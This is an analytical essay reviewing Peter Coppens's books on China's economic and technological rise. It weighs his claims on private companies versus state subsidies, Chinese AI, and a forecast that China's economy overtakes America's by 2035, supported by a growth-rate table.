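The Dutch edition appeared in late 2025 and the English edition on 25 February 2026. Coppens divides China's rise into four "miracles". The first began around 1990, when export zones such as Shenzhen turned the country into the world's low-cost factory. The second began in 2008, when China started to become a digital pioneer, with mobile payments and its own platforms. The third, advanced manufacturing, began in 2015 with Made in China 2025, the government's plan to lead in ten strategic industries. The fourth is due by 2035 and would make China an innovation power.

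Coppens writes that the West missed the warnings each time. It noticed the digital pioneers only when TikTok and the fashion seller SHEIN reached America, and the advanced factories only in 2023, when Western carmakers realised they depended on China for electric cars.

The scheme is a useful summary of three decades, though some of the examples fit poorly. Coppens includes League of Legends among the signs of Chinese creativity that Westerners missed, but a Los Angeles studio developed the game and Tencent bought the studio. The fourth miracle is also still a plan, whereas the first three have already happened.

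He explains why the fourth might succeed through the example of Dick Fosbury, the American high jumper who went over the bar backwards in 1968 and changed the sport. Many Westerners compare China's technological advances to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked America in 1957. Coppens thinks Fosbury is the better comparison because China's real novelty is its method. Western companies start with quality and then scale up, while Chinese companies start with volume and reach quality through it.

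He calls this outside-in innovation. In the foreword to Coppens's Dutch edition, the consultant Öztürk Taspinar describes it as starting from market validation instead of internal research and development. The American strategist Andrea Kates, who wrote the foreword to the English edition, uses Xiaomi as her example. Hinssen supplies most of the details.

Xiaomi began with a need that customers already had. In 2011 it entered a crowded market with a cheap phone that looked like an iPhone and ran on Google's Android. It sold its phones almost at cost to gain volume, and kept changing the software in response to requests from groups of users. By 2014 it was China's largest phone maker. It also let other companies' smart devices connect to its phones, which made it inconvenient for customers to switch brands. It moved on to something more ambitious only after that, and now makes the SU7 Ultra,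 an electric car that Kates compares with a Porsche.

Coppens claims that the same sequence works for patents, talent and basic research. He points out that China has increased its research budget elevenfold since 2000 and, by The Economist's count, overtook America and Europe in high-impact papers by 2022. These are mostly measures of quantity, and he concedes that experts dispute how sophisticated the work is. Kates reports that Chinese companies accounted for 42% of licensing deals with global drug companies in 2025, and for no major ones in 2018. This is better evidence of quality than counts of patents or papers, because foreign buyers are paying for the drugs themselves.

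The method is also less new than the Fosbury comparison suggests. In his first book, Coppens described how Japan copied American technology and Korea then improved on Japanese methods before each came to lead in some industries. Starting with a cheap version of a known product is a sensible way to catch up, but it is less clear what a company should do once it has nobody left to copy. Coppens asks whether hundreds of Chinese biotechnologists working towards a new cancer drug would beat a dozen Western ones who are free to experiment, and answers that it depends on the team, the timing and a lot of luck.

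Fosbury's technique also depended on a soft mat, because it was too risky to land that way on sand. Similarly, Xiaomi had a vast home market, which a Belgian company lacks, where it could sell phones at almost no profit.

### From inspiration to warning

In 2019, Coppens left it to his readers whether to adopt any Chinese models, but warned that a "tsunami" of Chinese companies might reach Western shores in five to ten years. He began the third book in 2024, at the start of that period, and says he wrote it "out of genuine concern for Europe". He now compares the West to a crew fighting off attackers on deck while the ship springs a leak below. The leak is China, which he says is making the West "increasingly irrelevant". In the last chapter, he asks whether the game is over, and the subtitle advertises more than a hundred tips to help managers stay in it.

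## Three disputed claims: the state, AI and overtaking America

### Private companies and the Chinese state

In *China's Next Miracle*, Coppens argues that Chinese companies succeeded more often "despite the system" than because of the Party-state. The Chinese brands that foreigners know and fear, such as Huawei, Tencent, BYD and DJI, are private. They had less support than state-owned companies, he writes, and had to survive corruption, weak courts, refused licences and rivals with dubious overcapacity.

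Beijing expects state companies to invest for the sake of growth, keep people in work and sometimes sell at a loss. Coppens doubts that many Western companies would accept Chinese subsidies if they had to take the drawbacks too. He compares the private companies that survive to a boxer who has trained hard and taken thousands of punches, so it hardly matters which power food he eats.

In his 2025 essay, Coppens applies this to electric cars. He ranks subsidies far below fast scaling and fierce domestic competition as a cause of China's huge output. Chinese customers bought 83% of the electric cars the country made in 2024, at half the European price, and he concludes that the extra capacity is meant for the Chinese market.

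His list of private companies is slightly oversimplified. It includes Lenovo, which started with money from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Hisense, which the city of Qingdao owned for most of its history. A bigger problem is that he compares private Chinese companies with state-owned ones. A European carmaker competing with BYD needs to know whether BYD gets more state help than European carmakers do.

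*Foul Play?*, a 2024 study for the Kiel Institute by Bickenbach, Dohse and colleagues, found that BYD's direct subsidies grew from €220 million in 2020 to €2.1 billion in 2022, about 3.5% of its revenue. It estimated that China spends three to nine times as much on industrial subsidies, relative to the size of its economy, as countries such as the United States and Germany. In October 2024 the European Union imposed duties to offset the subsidies it had found. The rates were 17% for BYD and 18.8% for Geely, both private companies. The state-owned SAIC's rate was 35.3%, partly because it had not cooperated fully.

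These figures partly support Coppens. The private carmakers got lower rates than the state-owned one, and a subsidy of 3.5% of revenue cannot explain why a car sells for half the price. But direct subsidies are only part of the help. In *The Chinese EV Dilemma*, Scott Kennedy (2024) counted about $230 billion of government support for electric cars between 2009 and 2023, most of it rebates and tax exemptions for buyers. That money helped build the home market that Coppens cites when he plays down subsidies. Kennedy also found that support per car fell by about two-thirds between 2018 and 2023, so the industry now depends on it much less.

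Coppens himself gives the state a larger role when he explains the breakthrough of China's electric cars. He writes that it came from a "planned transition" to a greener society that depends less on the West. Speakers Associates promises his audiences a lesson on "the state-built EV supply chain". Electric cars were also part of Made in China 2025, alongside robots, aircraft, ships and medical equipment.

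The plan largely worked, according to Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, which summarises the consultancy's 2025 assessment for the US Chamber of Commerce. China made substantial progress in replacing imports and foreign firms at home and became globally competitive in fields such as electric cars and communications equipment, but significant vulnerabilities remained.

The state also helps to create the competition that Coppens credits. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, the Harvard researcher describes an "investor-state" that puts public capital into companies once Beijing has made a technology a national mission. Local governments join in, and Chen says the mobilisation can lead to reckless investment and overcapacity. A company like BYD then has to beat dozens of rivals that also received public money.

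Two other Flemish observers put more weight on the state and on Europe's dependence, though neither was replying to Coppens. Jonathan Holslag, who teaches international relations at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told the geography magazine AGORA in 2017 that China practised "capitalism under a strong state". He called it a normal rising power, which first protects its young industries and then opens markets abroad for its surplus. He said it also wanted its own supply chains, from mines and ships to shops. He had seen a document with a calculation, to the ton, of how many rails China could export if it won certain railway contracts. Coppens advises managers to watch private companies and not state support, but those who do so may miss why so many Chinese companies start exporting at once.

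Tom Van de Weghe's view is closer to Coppens's. He told Filip Michiels, in *Het idee dat we de Chinezen wel snel even zullen veranderen* (2026), that Europeans are wrong to explain China's rise by state money alone, and pointed to its engineers and long investment in education. But he also said that local governments keep hundreds of loss-making factories open because closing them would put too many people out of work. He warned Europeans not to confuse predictability with reliability, and said that a company that moves its research to China gives up its last advantage.

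To settle the question, researchers would have to compare companies in the same industry that received different amounts of state help, including cheap loans and land, but good figures on those are scarce. For now, the answer seems to depend on the industry. SHEIN and TikTok grew with little state money, which fits "despite the system". Electric car makers had years of state support but also faced tough competition. In advanced chips, the state has spent heavily and China is still far behind, as Coppens acknowledges.

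### Chinese AI

In May 2019, Coppens told Hinssen that Chinese companies were winning the AI race "one real-life application at a time". China had been about thirty years behind in many fields, he said, so it could rebuild whole industries around AI instead of upgrading them. It also had problems, such as pollution and an ageing population, that manpower alone could not solve. While Silicon Valley worked on projects that might pay off in ten or twenty years, he argued, Chinese companies sold voice assistants and face recognition that customers wanted now. Those products collected data, which improved the algorithms.

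He was right that China was quick to put AI to use, but his point about data did not apply to chatbots. OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT mostly on text, much of it from the internet, so the data from China's shopping and payment apps gave Chinese companies little advantage.

In nexxworks' *What you need to know about Generative AI in China* (December 2023), Coppens disputed the view that China had missed its chance in generative AI. He said Baidu and others had been building large language models before ChatGPT came out, but the government had not let them release the models to the public until the summer of 2023. Some 130 Chinese models had appeared since then, and he cited an estimate that China had developed 40% of the world's large language models, against 50% for the United States. The big technology companies led because start-ups lacked the money for chips and computing power.

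A count of models is a poor measure of quality, and the start-ups soon did better than the count suggested. DeepSeek, funded by a hedge fund, and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, produced some of China's best systems. But 01.AI, one of the start-ups Coppens had singled out, stopped training the largest models in early 2025. He was right about the importance of big companies' money, since Alibaba is a major investor in Moonshot.

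In the same interview, he predicted that generative AI would help turn China from the factory of the world into its leading provider of services. Services then made up 54% of the Chinese economy, up from 22% in the 1980s, compared with 78% in America. Coppens returns to this idea in a chapter of *China's Next Miracle* called "Service factory of the world", which has sections on Chinese AI agents "conquering the world", the rise of robots, and cheap open-source models.

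American companies still have the most capable AI models, but their lead has narrowed. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, finds that the country is closing in on the United States in both models and applications.

Chinese companies do better on adoption. MERICS reports that many people and firms in China already use language models, and Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also have users in America. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied a lot on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. Airbnb used Qwen even though the best American models were also available to it. Coppens's emphasis on cheap open models has held up better than his other themes in AI.

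Chen thinks that the spread of AI through the economy will eventually matter more than who has the best model. Coppens made a similar argument in 2019, but he stressed the role of consumers, while Chen stresses that of the state. In August 2025 Beijing issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI, and in December eight ministries set targets for individual production processes in industries such as shipbuilding, steel and textiles. Chen is cautious about robots because humanoid robots' hands still lack human dexterity, and a model trained on text cannot judge distances and moving objects on a factory floor.

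Chips are the main constraint. MERICS lists limited access to advanced chips as one of Chinese AI's vulnerabilities. In 2023 Coppens said that American export bans had made Huawei more advanced, the opposite of what Washington wanted. Chen's figures partly support him. Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for AI chips rose from less than 10% before the American controls of 2022 to nearly 50% three years later. But Chen believes that American policy has slowed China's leading AI laboratories.

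Much of the dispute comes from the word "winning". *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025) discusses the same prediction from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who later softened it. Huang wanted to sell chips to China, and Coppens, according to London Speaker Bureau, sells a talk called "AI Behind the Great Wall". If winning means having the best model, benchmarks can settle the matter, and so far they contradict Coppens's prediction. If it means making the most use of AI, the measure is how many companies in each country rely on it every day and how much more they produce because of it, which is far harder to determine.

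Coppens says little about the safety or regulation of AI. Regulation came up in the podcast episode accompanying the 2023 interview, but nexxworks left it out of the written highlights. None of the section titles in the book's AI chapter refers to regulation, safety or misuse. This is a serious gap for an audience of possible partners and customers. Face++, one of his 2019 examples of AI that sells, belongs to Megvii, which the United States put on a trade blacklist in October 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang.

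European laboratories also face these risks. MERICS's *AI entanglements* (2023) identified nearly 37,000 AI papers that researchers in Europe and China wrote together between 2017 and 2022. More than 16,000 of them involved Chinese institutions that the military controls or has close ties with. But the report also ranks China with the European Union as a leader in AI governance, partly for its rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI.

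### The standard for innovation by 2025

In 2019 Coppens expected China to set the world's standard for innovation by 2025. The agency Speakers Associates calls his predictions "largely borne out". Its evidence is a list of successful companies, including Temu, which did not exist until 2022. The agency also counts ten sectors where the book has only eight, and may have taken that number from Made in China 2025. A fairer test is whether companies elsewhere now follow Chinese ones in the industries the book covers.

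He was most clearly right about mobility. Factories in China made more than 70% of the world's electric cars in 2024. Volkswagen bought a stake in XPENG and uses its technology in cars for the Chinese market. He was also right about media, since Instagram and YouTube copied TikTok's short-video format.

His record on finance is mixed. The agency counts Ant, the company behind Alipay, as a success, and China did show the world how to pay by phone. But in November 2020 Beijing stopped Ant's stock market listing, which would have been the largest ever, and by 2023 the company was worth about a quarter of its planned listing value. His forecast for education went wrong. China had some of the world's most valuable online tutoring companies until July 2021, when the government banned them from making a profit on school subjects. Both cases fit his view that private companies have to succeed despite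 the system, but they also show how quickly the system can overturn a forecast about an industry.

Whether China leads across the whole economy depends on the measure. In his essay, Coppens cites the Australian think tank ASPI, which found China leading in 57 of 64 critical technologies, whereas America had led in 60 of them in 2007. ASPI counts highly cited research papers, so a country can lead its ranking without making the best products. The Global Innovation Index, which he also cites, ranked China 11th in 2024, up from 43rd in 2010.

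In its 2016 guidelines, Beijing aimed for China to become one of the leading innovative countries by 2030 and a global scientific power by 2050. In its publicity for Coppens, nexxworks presents the 2030 goal as world leadership, which is a faster timetable than Beijing's.

### Overtaking the American economy

In 2022 Coppens wrote that China would normally become the world's greatest economic and political power before 2030. Many others expected this too. The British consultancy CEBR had forecast in December 2020 that China would have the largest economy in 2028, and nexxworks gives the same year on its page about his talks.

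That forecast has almost certainly failed. The International Monetary Fund estimates that the American economy was worth about $30.6 trillion in 2025 and the Chinese economy about $19.4 trillion, or 63% as much, down from about three-quarters in 2021. To catch up by 2029, China's economy would have to grow about 12% a year faster than America's, measured in dollars.

In *China's Next Miracle*, Coppens moves the date to 2035. He asks "what if" China then had the largest economy by nominal GDP (output at current prices). He says this would require China to grow by an average of 5% a year and America by less than 1%, with a stable exchange rate and debts rising equally fast in both countries. He writes that the book offers no prediction of China's economic future, but in the same paragraph he calls the idea "my prediction as a China expert". He wants managers to prepare for it, so they can fairly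 judge it as a forecast.

The American economy is 1.58 times as large as the Chinese one. If China grew by 5% a year and America by 1%, that ratio would shrink over ten years by a factor of (1.05/1.01)¹⁰, or about 1.47, leaving America 7% ahead. For China to catch up within the decade at 5% a year, America could grow by only about 3% in total (1.05¹⁰/1.58 ≈ 1.03), or roughly 0.3% a year. American growth averaged about 1.5% a year even in the ten years after 2007, which included the financial crisis.

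| Chinese growth per year | American growth per year | Chinese economy in 2035, as a share of the American one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 100% |
| 5% | 1% | 93% |
| 5% | 2% | 85% |
| 4% | 2% | 77% |

AI makes such slow American growth even less likely. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* cites an IMF prediction that AI could add as much as 5.4% to American GDP over a decade. That is about 0.5% a year, which alone is more than the American economy could grow if China were to reach parity.

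Coppens's conditions also leave out inflation. China's overall price level fell between 2023 and 2025 while American prices rose, and the yuan had lost value against the dollar since 2021. China's real output could therefore grow faster than America's while its GDP fell further behind in dollars.

A stronger yuan could also help prove him right. If China grew by 5% a year and America by 2%, with equal inflation, the yuan would have to rise by about 18% against the dollar for the two economies to be the same size in 2035. This is more plausible than a decade of near-stagnation in America, though ten more years of 5% growth is optimistic. Adjusted for price differences between the two countries, China's economy overtook America's about a decade ago.

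Coppens takes confidence from the West's record of misjudging China. He lists five errors since 1980, such as the belief after 2010 that China could never really innovate without Western help, and argues that 45 years of error cannot be chance. But Westerners did not always underestimate China. In the 1980s, some correctly predicted strong growth but wrongly expected it to make China democratic. Forecasters who expected China to have the largest economy by 2028 or 2030, including Coppens, overestimated it.

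Readers can check his new date before 2035. If China is on course, its economy should be about 80% of the size of America's by 2030.
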